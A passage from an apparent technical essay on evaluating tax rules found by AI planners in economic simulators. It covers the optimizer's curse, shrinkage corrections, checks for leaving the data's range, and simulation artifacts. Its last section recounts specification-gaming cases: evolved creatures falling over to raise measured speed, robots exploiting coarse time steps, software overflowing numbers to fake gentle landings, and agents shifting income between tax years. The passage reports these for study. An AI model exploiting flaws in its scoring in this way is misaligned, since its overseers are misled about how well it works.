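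The elasticity of 3 may also reflect quirks of the simulation. It was chosen because it scores best, not measured from anyone's behaviour, so it compensates for every mismatch between the formula and this particular economy. With only 4 agents, one builder's decisions can move the whole market, which may greatly exaggerate the effect of trade. The utilitarian gain falls from 8 to 2 per cent with 10 agents, which is consistent with that exaggeration but doesn't prove it, since the 10-agent world also has a larger map. A government that adopted an elasticity of 3 would be cutting taxes sharply because of how 4 simulated agents trade wood and stone.

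### Later simulators

Later work has added more agents, more realistic economics and real data. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid world with the Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard model of households that save to protect themselves against uncertain earnings. Up to 10,000 households choose how much to work and save, and the government taxes income, wealth and consumption. Saving is an important response that the AI Economist lacked. The starting conditions come from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, a US household survey. The paper also reports "tax evasion", but its households still cannot hide income, and they reduce their tax by changing how much they work and save.

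TaxAI also gives reason to doubt that relearning produces one dependable forecast. The researchers trained the planner and 100 households with seven different learning algorithms, each time to maximize social welfare. GDP per person ranged from 1.0 million to 17 million in the simulator's units. Both the taxes and the household behaviour differed between algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, a 17-fold range is far larger than the effect of most tax reforms.

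Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations*, presented their method as a response to the Lucas critique. In TaxAI, they held the government's taxes fixed while the households learned their best response, then improved the taxes, and repeated the process. They measured how far the result was from an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. With 100 households, the distance was 0.002, compared with 3.161 without the alternation. This suggests that the agents had very nearly finished learning.

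The economy in which the agents had learned to live was nevertheless implausible. Under the US federal tax, it lasted about 290 years on average with 100 households but only one year with 1,000. With 1,000 households, GDP per person was about 78 million times as high under the learned tax as under the federal one. A simulator in which the existing tax rule ends the economy within a year is a poor guide to whether another rule would be better.

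The same researchers trained some households to imitate real data instead of behaving as the method recommends. GDP rose with the share of households that followed the method's recommendations, and the researchers concluded that governments should encourage people to follow them. A more cautious conclusion is that the forecast gain depends on people behaving in ways that the data do not show.

More recent projects cover a wider range of institutions and policies. In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that taxes learned in the AI Economist's wood-and-stone economy transfer poorly. Their simulator has 11 types of role, including central banks, pension authorities and monopolies, and they list 25 problems it can address, none of which is hidden income. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance* (2025) extends TaxAI with a basic income that the planner learns together with the taxes.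 *ADAGE* (2025) designs taxes in an economy based on TaxAI and reports higher welfare than with no tax, because households work less. The size of such a gain depends directly on how heavily the utility function penalizes work.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, used real data instead of relearning. They trained a neural network on interviews from 2014 to 2018 to copy how US households changed their spending and working hours, then kept it fixed under every tax. The simulated households can react to a change in their circumstances, but only in the way the network learned from those years. For 2020 to 2024, the predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent. The network was much worse at predicting changes in individual households' hours, accounting for only about 11 per cent of their variation. It also predicted that 7 per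 cent of households would do no paid work, when the real figure was 24 per cent.

The researchers then had a language model choose taxes to raise GDP. When it could test candidates in the simulator first, simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when it could not, or 10.29 per cent higher in a version with an epidemic. The same simulator produced all of these scores. The gain came mainly from lower taxes that led households to work more, with total hours up by 13.29 per cent in the version without an epidemic. The gain therefore depends on changes in working hours, which the network predicts less well than changes in spending. Errors about individual households may partly cancel out in the total, but the interviews record how hours changed alongside other circumstances, which does not establish what a tax cut would cause.

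## Correcting reported gains for selection among many candidate rules

*Economic World Model* scores its optimized rule in the same simulator used to choose it. This overstates the gain on average, even if the simulator does not generally overrate rules. The overestimate depends mainly on how many rules the planner tried and how large the simulator's errors are, so an analyst can estimate it and subtract it from the reported gain.

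### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let a be the rule with the highest simulated welfare and b the rule that is really best. Then

S(a) − W(a) ≥ S(a) − W(b) ≥ S(b) − W(b)

The left inequality holds because W(b) is at least as high as W(a), and the right one because S(a) is at least as high as S(b). Suppose the simulator's errors average zero for each rule. Rule b is best whatever the simulator's scores are, so the right-hand side averages zero. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever the planner might pick a rule other than b.

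To see how large the bias can be, suppose n rules are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. If F(v) is the probability that one score falls below v, the probability that all n do is F(v)^n. This formula gives the distribution of the highest score, from which its average can be calculated.

| Equally good rules tried | Average overestimate of the winner |
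|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

If s is 1 per cent of welfare and none of 1,000 rules raises welfare, the best-scoring rule will still appear to raise it by about 3.24 per cent. Picking the best of only 10 simulated options produces nearly half that overestimate.

The overestimate is smaller when the rules differ in true value, because the best one is then selected more often. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three rules with evenly spaced true values. They report an average overestimate of 0.85s if the rules are equally good, 0.54s if neighbouring values are s apart and 0.07s if they are 3s apart. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22s because of an error in its simulation.

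Errors that rules share also matter less, since they raise or lower every score together. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate for 1,000 rules falls from 3.24s to about 1.02s. Planners often make each new rule by slightly adjusting the last one, so the table may well exaggerate the bias in their results.

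### Noise and structural error

Part of the simulator's error is noise from the random events in each run, such as who loses a job or catches a virus. If this noise has standard deviation σ in one run, averaging m runs reduces it to σ/√m, so more runs can make it as small as the budget allows. Averaging doesn't reduce structural error, because that error is the same in every run.

In an invented example, a planner tests 100 tax schedules and measures each one's gain over the status quo as a percentage of welfare. The schedules' real gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Structural error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 3 points, so averaging nine runs per schedule reduces it to 1 point. If the real gains, structural error and noise are independent and normal, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 1),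 or about 2.45 points. The best of 100 schedules will score about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is 2.51 × 2.45 = 6.1 points.

On average, that score divides in proportion to the three variances. About 1 point is real gain, 4 points are structural error and 1 point is noise. If the analyst runs the winning schedule another 900 times with fresh random seeds, the noise almost disappears and the score falls to about 5.1. Four-fifths of that is structural error, which no further runs will remove. Testing 1,000 schedules instead of 100 doesn't help much either. It raises the winning score from 6.1 to 7.9, but the real gain only from 1.0 to 1.3.

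The probabilities assigned to structural error describe the analyst's uncertainty about where the simulator is wrong and by how much. The error itself is not random, since a simulator that leaves out tax evasion leaves it out every time. The analyst should assume that errors average zero only if they have no idea which way the errors go. A simulator without evasion will tend to overrate high tax rates, and the analyst should adjust for that separately before applying the arithmetic here.

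### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement made beforehand about how large real gains usually are, and to choose the rule with the best combined value. Suppose the prior for a rule's real gain is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the simulator reports a gain of x with an error of standard deviation s. By Bayes' theorem, the expected real gain is

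(s²·m + τ²·x) / (s² + τ²)

The corrected gain is a weighted average of the prior mean and the simulated gain. The larger the simulator's error, the closer the corrected gain is to the prior mean, so the correction is called *shrinkage*.

If a schedule like the winner above has a simulated gain of 5 points after the fresh runs, and m = 0, τ = 1 and s = 2, its corrected gain is (0 + 5)/(4 + 1) = 1 point. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so there is roughly a 13 per cent chance that the schedule is worse than the status quo.

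Shrinkage can also change which rule ranks first. Suppose another schedule has a simulated gain of only 2 points but relies on responses that the data cover well, so its error is 0.5. With the same prior, its corrected gain is 2/1.25 = 1.6 points, and it should rank above the schedule with the higher simulated gain. If every rule has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage changes the reported gains but not the ranking.

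The formula doesn't include the number of rules tried. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, who work on product experiments at Meta, prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that no further adjustment is needed if each option has its own real effect, drawn from the prior. Further adjustment is needed if a team tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests. The equivalent for a planner would be to run one tax schedule with 50 random seeds and report the best run.

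The result depends heavily on the prior. If τ is 2 instead of 1, the corrected gain in the first case is 2.5 points instead of 1. Mudd and colleagues estimate τ from how much the results of earlier experiments vary beyond what noise can explain. A large technology company has thousands of experiments to draw on, but a finance ministry may have only a few comparable reforms with measured effects.

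### How often researchers skip the correction

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses another common name for this bias, the winner's curse. In a search of the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024, Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers that estimate a model from data, use it to find a better way of making decisions, and report the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 of the 53 did so with the same model they had used to find the better decisions.

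Only five of the 53 papers tried to correct for the problem. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of these allowed for the effect of optimization. The survey selected papers whose abstracts reported a gain, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is in research generally. Most of the papers were about pricing and revenue or healthcare, but the method is the same when a planner reports the simulated welfare of its own best rule.

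Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement to find out how large a false gain could be. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns people to maximize total predicted employment. The simulation copied the setting of the Bansak team's US study, with 33,000 past refugees to learn from, 1,000 new ones to place and 43 locations.

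In the simulated world, a refugee's chance of employment was half a personal score plus half a score for the location. Each location's score was the same for everyone, and every location was full. If two refugees swapped places, one person's chances rose by as much as the other's fell, so no assignment could raise total expected employment.

The 2018 method nevertheless reported gains of about 60 per cent. Two other kinds of prediction model gave smaller false gains, although their order changed in other versions of the simulation. The researchers also scored each assignment with models retrained on resampled data. This removed most of the false gain for one kind of model, reduced it for another and left it as large or larger for the third.

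### Why the usual defences fail

Papers that report a gain from a model tend to defend that gain in one of four ways. Bastani and colleagues show that a large false gain is possible even when all four defences hold.

The most common defence, offered in 25 of the 53 papers, is that the model predicts accurately. Accuracy is an average over the cases in the data, but an optimizer looks for the cases with the highest predictions, including many that the model overrates. If such cases are rare in the data, they barely affect average accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a straight-line model with almost no average error recommends a worthless choice.

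Random assignment in the original data addresses a different problem. If officials had sent the most employable refugees to Denver, a model might attribute their success to Denver. Random assignment prevents that mistake, but it doesn't give the model more data about unusual combinations of person and place, or correct a model of the wrong form.

A model flexible enough to represent the truth, whatever it is, would learn it given unlimited data. With limited data, it would also learn the noise, so its designers pull uncertain estimates towards a simpler pattern. This makes the model wrong in the same direction each time where data are thin, and an optimizer can exploit those errors too.

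Sample splitting seems to be the strongest protection, but it doesn't remove systematic errors that the models share. The researcher trains one model to choose the decisions and a second, on separate data, to score them. The second model has different noise, so it won't repeat the first one's chance errors. However, two models of the same form also share systematic errors. The reported value therefore equals the true value plus the second model's average error on the chosen decisions, which may not be zero.

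The equivalent for a policy simulator would be to calibrate two copies of the same code to different years of tax records. Workers in both copies would be unable to postpone their pay, so the false gain from the alternating tax would also appear in the second copy.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by estimating the gain again with methods that rely less on the model or not at all. The simplest method uses only refugees whom the resettlement agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It requires placements to be close to random, and the researchers say this agency's were.

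On the original data, where 33.7 per cent of refugees had found work, the old method estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points. The model-free estimate was 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Other versions of the analysis varied the data, the assignment method and the treatment of small locations. The model-free estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of the ten intervals included zero.

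Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the 2018 results. They suggest that their prediction models underestimated how much the right location helps, which would offset the bias. Every estimate is positive, which makes it more likely that the algorithm helps, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the original figure was accurate. An interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is compatible with both no gain and twice the reported gain. The versions also reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

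The reply is consistent with the simulation. Bastani and colleagues claimed that the old method would report a large gain whether or not there was one, not that the real algorithm was useless.

A randomized trial in Switzerland has since tested this more directly. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,000 cases (individuals or families) for three years. Half received a recommendation from the algorithm and half received one that imitated existing practice. The algorithm raised the share of months in work from 22.3 per cent by 2.2 percentage points (confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), a relative gain of about 10 per cent. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the relative gain was about 17 per cent.

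The earlier test on Swiss historical data had projected that employment would rise from 15 to 26 per cent, which the Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the algorithm's developer, described as a 73 per cent increase. The gap between 73 and 10 per cent is what one would expect from the optimizer's curse, but it could also have arisen because the trial measured employment differently, gave the algorithm few facts about each person and let it fill only about half of the places.

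### Other corrections and what they assume

Shrinkage needs a prior, but *post-selection inference* and *cross-fitting* do not. Post-selection inference calculates how the winning estimate would vary across repetitions of the experiment that had the same winner. It discounts the estimate heavily if the rule barely won, and hardly at all if it won easily. Cross-fitting chooses a winner with half of the data and estimates its gain with the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

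Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such methods in simulated experiments and found that none was always best. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed greatly. A hybrid form of post-selection inference gave intervals wider than necessary. Removing bias tends to make an estimate less precise, so a correction can leave officials unable to tell whether a good rule beats the current one.

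Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula that estimates the bias without repeating the optimization. The formula requires a known cost function that gives the correct cost of any decision in any circumstances, and it treats only the circumstances as uncertain. When the planner uses a simulator of human behaviour, the cost function is uncertain too.

Most of these corrections assume that the estimate for each option is right on average before selection. This holds for a randomized experiment with a short list of options, but not for a simulator with a structural error. For a planner, cross-fitting means choosing the rule with one set of random seeds and scoring it with another, which corrects for noise but not for the structural error.

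The hybrid shrinkage that Mudd and colleagues recommend is risky here because, to protect real breakthroughs, it discounts very large estimates less than ordinary shrinkage does. Their usual settings replace τ² in the formula with (x² + τ²)/4. If τ is 1 and s is 2, ordinary shrinkage reduces a simulated gain of 20 points to 4, while the hybrid version reduces it only to about 19. That may be sensible for an experiment on real users, but when a tax schedule raises simulated welfare by 20 per cent, the cause is more likely a fault in the simulator.

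Ordinary shrinkage can't detect a particular fault. With a prior mean of zero, it never turns a simulated gain into a loss, so the alternating tax would still have appeared to raise revenue.

### Reporting a corrected gain

An analyst who has to report the gain from an optimized rule can proceed as follows.

1. Before the search begins, write down the prior and the expected size of structural error, with reasons. The best evidence on structural error is a record of the simulator's past forecasts for real reforms and what happened afterwards, like the British comparison of forecast and actual dividend payments. Errors for unfamiliar rules are probably larger than that record suggests.
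2. Keep a log of every rule the planner scores, including those from abandoned searches and earlier versions of the simulator. Selection among versions inflates the result just as selection among rules does.
3. Run the winning rule and the status quo rule again with fresh seeds, using the same seeds for both, until noise is small compared with the expected structural error. Don't choose a different winner on the basis of these runs without another fresh set.
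4. Apply the shrinkage formula, with s² equal to the variance of the structural error plus that of the remaining noise. Do the same for the runners-up if their structural errors are likely to differ, because the ranking may change.
5. Publish the score from the search, the score from the fresh runs and the corrected gain side by side, with the number of rules tried and the values of m, τ and s. In the invented example, these three figures would be about 6, 5 and 1 per cent.
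6. State how large the structural error would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that introducing the new schedule costs 0.5 per cent of welfare. With a fresh score of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the corrected gain is 5/(1 + s²), which exceeds the cost only if s is below 3 points. Officials can then ask whether the simulator has ever been that accurate about a reform of this kind.

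## Checking whether a rule leaves the range the simulator was fitted to

People judge a simulator's accuracy on the rules and circumstances in its data, but a planner can often raise simulated welfare by moving people out of those circumstances. An analyst can check for this before anyone adopts the rule, using mostly existing data.

### How a rule moves people out of the data

In an invented example, a simulator predicts working hours with an average error of 2 per cent for people with one job and 50 per cent for people with two. Under the current rule, only 1 per cent of workers have two jobs, so the overall error is about 2.5 per cent and the simulator looks accurate. The planner finds that exempting second jobs from tax raises simulated welfare, because 30 per cent of simulated workers take one. Under the new rule, the same simulator has an overall error of about 16 per cent.

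A new rule can itself change how often each circumstance occurs, which is called *policy-induced distribution shift*. Average accuracy weights the simulator's errors by how common each circumstance was in the past, but the forecast for a new rule depends on how common each will be under that rule. The optimizer's curse adds further error.

A new rule can also change how people respond when their measured circumstances stay the same. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2020) gives an example that separates the two problems. A government without a welfare programme wants to know how many unmarried mothers would stop working if it paid a benefit to those without a job. With a benefit of 6,000, a woman who has 5,000 of other income and could earn 20,000 would have 25,000 if she worked and 11,000 if she didn't. A woman who has 11,000 of other income and could earn 14,000 already faces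 that choice, so her behaviour can be used to forecast the first woman's.

The forecast fails if the data contain nobody like the second woman, a problem that more varied data would solve. It also fails if mothers feel ashamed to claim welfare, because 6,000 from the state is then worth less to them than 6,000 of their own. Data from before the programme can't reveal this shame, however many women they cover. Checks on coverage address the first problem but can easily miss the second.

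### An accurate line with a worthless optimum

Even when the data cover the new rule, a simulator can be accurate on average and wrong at the one point the planner chooses. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a single treatment, t, that can take any value from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then falls steeply to 0 at t = 1. For example, t could be the share of training costs that a state refunds to employers, with firms inventing courses once the refund is nearly complete.

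The data are as good as data can be. They are unlimited, free of noise and spread evenly over all values of t, as in a perfect randomized trial. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and the best-fitting slope is

(1 + 0.99) × 100 / 2 = 99.5

The mean squared error is 0.01 × (4 − 0.01) × 100² / 12, or about 33, so the root-mean-square error is about 5.8 on a scale of 100. Since the line always rises, the optimizer picks t = 1. The line predicts an outcome of 99.5 there, but the actual outcome is 0, while t = 0.99 would have produced 100.

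The typical error is only about 0.9 for treatments up to 0.99 but about 57 in the last hundredth of the range. An analyst who measured the fit only among the cases closest to the chosen treatment would have seen the fault, so this check is worth doing for any optimized rule. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one dimension. When a rule depends on dozens of personal characteristics, there are many more places where a large error could go unnoticed.

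A straight line is the wrong form for this problem, but the second example uses a model of the right form. Officials send nearly all refugees to town B and very few to town A. A refugee's prospects depend only on one personal score, not on the town. The model allows for an effect of the score everywhere plus an extra effect in B. Almost everyone in the data lives in B, so the two effects are nearly impossible to tell apart.

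The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard method that keeps estimates stable by penalizing large coefficients (a form of regularization). The penalty is smallest when the method splits the effect equally between the score everywhere and the extra effect in B. Predictions for B are still right because the two halves add up to the true effect. In A, the model includes only half of the true effect, so it predicts that people with low scores would do better there than they really would. The optimizer assigns them to A and calculates a gain of about 0.2 times the true effect of one standard deviation of the score, although the real gain is zero.

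In their proof, the average error shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the false gain does not. Town A becomes rarer in the proof as the data accumulate, so the result doesn't apply where every option keeps a fixed share of the cases. But a planner that searches widely is likely to reach rare combinations in any dataset.

### The parallel in reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A program must learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new, much like a finance ministry with its tax returns. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the program fits its model to situations that past behaviour produced but uses it in those that the new behaviour leads to.

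They also give a formula for how far the real value of the new behaviour could fall below its simulated value. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

2γ(m + 2p) / (1 − γ)² + 4p / (1 − γ)

Here m is the model's error on the recorded data, p measures how much the new behaviour differs from the recorded behaviour (0 if identical, 1 if there is no overlap), and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. A model error of 0.01 with no change in behaviour allows a shortfall of 1.8. A change in behaviour of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 4, even if the model fits the data perfectly. These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. But the formula is of little use for public policy, because a new tax schedule sets rates that the old one never set. This makes p equal to 1, and the allowed shortfall is then far larger than the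 highest possible value of 10.

Robotics researchers usually respond by collecting more data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) recommends trying the new behaviour on the robot wherever the planner has exploited the model's errors, then retraining the model on the results. A government can rarely do that with a tax, so it has to rely on the four checks below. They are in order of effort, and the easiest needs no simulation.

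### Compare the rule's settings with past rules

The analyst lists each number in the new rule beside the lowest and highest values that number has taken in the calibration data. The alternating tax, with rates of 0 and 60 per cent, would fail this check in a country that has only ever charged 30 per cent.

A rule can combine settings in a new way even if each setting is within its past range. Suppose that past tax schedules had basic and top rates of 20 and 35 per cent, 25 and 45, and 30 and 50. A schedule of 20 and 50 stays within both ranges, but no past schedule combined a basic rate that low with a top rate that high. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), test for this with the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the observed cases. Predicting the outcome of a case outside the hull requires extrapolation. Calculating the hull is impractical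 with many variables, but they found a way to test a case in seconds without doing so.

They also proved that if two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ respectively, their predictions at a distance D from the centre can differ by as much as (L₁ + L₂) × D. Two models that fit past data equally well can therefore disagree more as a rule moves further from that data, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

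The hull test is of limited use for whole tax schedules because there are so few past ones. Twelve schedules with 20 settings each form a hull with no volume, so practically every new schedule falls outside it, including harmless ones. Regional differences in schedules provide more cases. The test can also pass a rule that lies in an empty area in the middle of the data, so King and Zeng recommend also measuring the rule's distance from the data. A rule whose settings resemble past ones may still put people in situations the data don't cover, for example by offering a modest benefit to a group that has never had one.

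### Count the agent-steps outside the data

The analyst records each simulated agent's circumstances and actions at every time step under the new rule, then calculates the share of these records that have no close match in the data used to fit the simulator. Some records will have no close match under any rule, so the analyst calculates the same share under the status quo rule as a baseline.

King and Zeng measure the distance between two cases by dividing their difference on each variable by that variable's range in the data, then averaging the results. If incomes range from 0 to 200,000 and weekly hours from 0 to 60, a person with 80,000 and 30 hours is at a distance of 0.1 from one with 60,000 and 36 hours. As a rule of thumb, they treat a record as near if its distance is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of records.

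They applied their tests to political science research on the effects of democracy. In their counterfactual, every autocracy in a large dataset became a full democracy and every full democracy became an autocracy. Of the 5,814 cases (each one country in one year), 71.6 per cent fell outside the hull. For autocracies turned into democracies, only 2.4 per cent of the records were near the average case. Researchers had published estimates of such effects for decades with little discussion of how far they were extrapolating.

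For a planner's rule, the analyst should also calculate how much of the simulated gain comes from unfamiliar agent-steps. If only 3 per cent of agent-steps are unfamiliar but they account for most of the gain, the rule depends on the part of the simulator with the least evidence behind it.

The result depends on which variables the analyst records. Under the alternating tax, simulated workers earn 50,000 every year, as in the data, so a count based on income alone would show nothing unusual. Adding each worker's current tax rate would make every agent-step unfamiliar. A more basic weakness is that the count covers only the states simulated people reach, and they may stay in familiar states because the simulator lacks a response that real people would have.

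A forecast that fails this check may still be right, because a good theory can hold well beyond the data that suggested it. King and Zeng argue in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, that researchers are seldom certain enough of their model's form to rely on it that far from the data. Officials should at least know when a forecast depends on theory alone.

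### Refit the simulator and measure disagreement

The analyst fits the simulator many times, using resampled data or different parameter values that match the past equally well, and runs the new rule and the status quo rule in every version. If the new rule does 4 per cent better than the status quo in some versions and 3 per cent worse in others, the data don't determine whether it is an improvement. Such spreads may be common. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2021) found considerable uncertainty in the policy predictions of an influential economic model of education and careers, even when counting only the uncertainty in its estimated parameters.

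In reinforcement learning, researchers measure how much models disagree for each situation and action separately. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest distance between any two models' predictions and ends a simulated run where that distance is too great. Without this safeguard, the planned behaviour performed worse than the behaviour it was meant to improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that labels a situation and action "unknown" when the models differ by more than a set threshold, then penalizes the program for going there. An analyst can use the same label to count unfamiliar agent-steps without choosing a measure of distance.

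Disagreement can be a strong sign that a task lies outside the training data. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests on simulated robots, average disagreement was 13 times as high on such tasks as on familiar ones for a hopping robot and 4 times as high for a running one. But *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and that using several of them only partly corrects this. Levine and colleagues add that a program needs much better uncertainty estimates to avoid bad actions than to explore, because exploration can tolerate some bad choices.

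Agreement among refits is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because every refit shares the structural errors of the original. With unlimited data, every refit of the straight line in Bastani and colleagues' example has a slope of 99.5, so they all lead to the same worthless choice.

### Forecast a past policy change

The most demanding check is to fit the simulator only to data from before a past reform, forecast the reform's effects and compare the forecast with what happened. Accuracy about the change in behaviour matters more than accuracy about its level, because a simulator that predicts no change can still get most people's behaviour right. Randomized trials of new programmes serve the same purpose if the analyst fits the simulator to the control group and forecasts the treated group's behaviour.

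Todd and Wolpin's survey contains both successes and failures. A fairly simple model of whether families send their children to school or to work reliably forecast the effects of cash payments in Mexico and Ecuador. In Canada, a trial topped up the earnings of welfare recipients who found full-time work, and researchers fitted a model of job search to its control group. The model predicted moves from welfare into work very well in British Columbia but less well in New Brunswick, so a simulator that predicts well in one place may not do so in another.

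This check can also reveal a change in how people respond. Families generally spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer, so a standard model predicted that Mexico's payments would lower that share, but it rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that paying the money to women changed who made the decisions. Checking total spending alone would not have revealed this change.

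If no suitable reform or trial exists, analysts can hold out data on people who live under a very different rule. Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, did this for welfare participation in the United States, where benefits vary widely between states. Holding out data makes the fitted model less precise, but it stops modelers from adjusting their assumptions until they match a known answer. Schorfheide and Wolpin examine this trade-off formally in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half of the data. The protection ends once modelers see the result and revise the simulator to fit it.

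If a simulator correctly forecasts the effects of a past reform, that supports trusting it only for the kinds of responses that reform prompted. A sudden tax rise would not have exposed the fault behind the alternating tax, because workers would have had no time to change when they were paid. A rise announced months ahead, like Britain's dividend reform, could have exposed it. The analyst should therefore work out which responses the new rule's gain depends on and choose a past reform that gave people a reason to respond in those ways.

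## Finding gains that come from timing, numerics or unfinished learning

Even when a rule stays within the range of the data, its gain can come from the mechanics of the simulation, such as when a run ends, how long a time step is or how far the agents have got in their training. An *artifact* is an effect of these mechanics that has no counterpart in the real world. Artifacts are easier to find than missing behaviour because the analyst can change the mechanics and check whether the gain remains, which takes computing time but no new data.

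### How runs start and end

Engineers have known about artifacts for decades. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk by repeatedly mutating designs and keeping the best. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and co-authors, the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over instead of walking. They started every run upright, so falling raised their average speed. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

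A planner can exploit a starting state in much the same way. If every simulated household begins with savings, a tax on savings collects a large sum once, which can look like steady income in a short run. A planner can also fit its rule to one particular start. In the 2022 version of the AI Economist, every run uses the same set of skills, and an agent's skill determines where it starts. On the four-agent map, the least skilled agent always begins near wood and the most skilled in an empty quarter. In a 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues assigned skills and starting places at random, which gives the planner less to fit.

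The score leaves out any costs and benefits that come after a run ends, so a planner scored over ten years will overvalue borrowing and undervalue schools. Hiding the date from the planner may not help. In another experiment in the collection, digital organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. The AI Economist's neural networks also have memory, so they could in principle learn to count the years.

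### Shifting income between tax years

In the AI Economist, an agent's tax depends only on its income in that tax year. Zheng and colleagues found that high earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent above that. An agent that earns 100 coins a year pays 80 over two years, but one that earns 200 and then nothing pays only 50. With the rates reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the alternating one 50. Consistent with this, agents shifted income under the learned taxes and the Saez tax, which have lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise throughout.

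Income shifting is real behaviour, as the British dividend reform showed, so a tax simulator ought to include it. But how much the agents shift depends partly on how the simulation is set up. Their utility counts accumulated coins, so a year without income does them little harm, while a real family would have to live on savings. This makes shifting too easy for the agents. It is also too hard in another way, because they must move some of the work itself, while a real business owner may only need to change the date on an invoice. The study has no real data to show which difference matters more.

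Zheng and colleagues report that this planner's tax lost more revenue the more the agents shifted their income, although it still raised more than the other taxes did. The shifting therefore did not inflate the planner's results. The gain would be false only if real people shifted more than the agents, as they do under the alternating tax.

### Coarse steps, limits and approximations

A simulator that updates once a month or once a year can miss what happens in between. One team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer parts. Evolution produced tiny robots whose undersides sank into the ground between steps, before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes moved them along.

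Climate economists use DICE, a model William Nordhaus first developed in 1992, to calculate the best tax on carbon emissions. Its earlier versions used ten-year time steps, and the 2016 version uses five-year steps. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a finding by Cai, Judd and Lontzek that ten-year steps raise the optimal carbon tax by up to roughly 50 per cent. Nobody designed an optimizer to exploit the long steps, but the tax those versions recommended would still have included the error.

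An optimizer can also exploit limits on the size of the numbers a computer can store. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software was applying forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a very gentle landing.

The AI Economist caps agents' skill, which removes the very highest earners. Zheng and colleagues explain that this cap makes the Saez formula give tax rates that fall as income rises, whereas the uncapped distribution would normally give rising rates. Falling rates also make income shifting profitable, so the cap changes both the tax that the planner had to beat and how agents avoid tax. Agents also cannot bid more than 10 coins for a unit of wood or stone. A house needs one of each, so a builder who earns 30 coins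 from a house never pays more than 20 for materials, however scarce they become. The planner also has to choose tax rates in steps of 5 percentage points, but this limit is fairly harmless because a government can adopt a rounded rate exactly.

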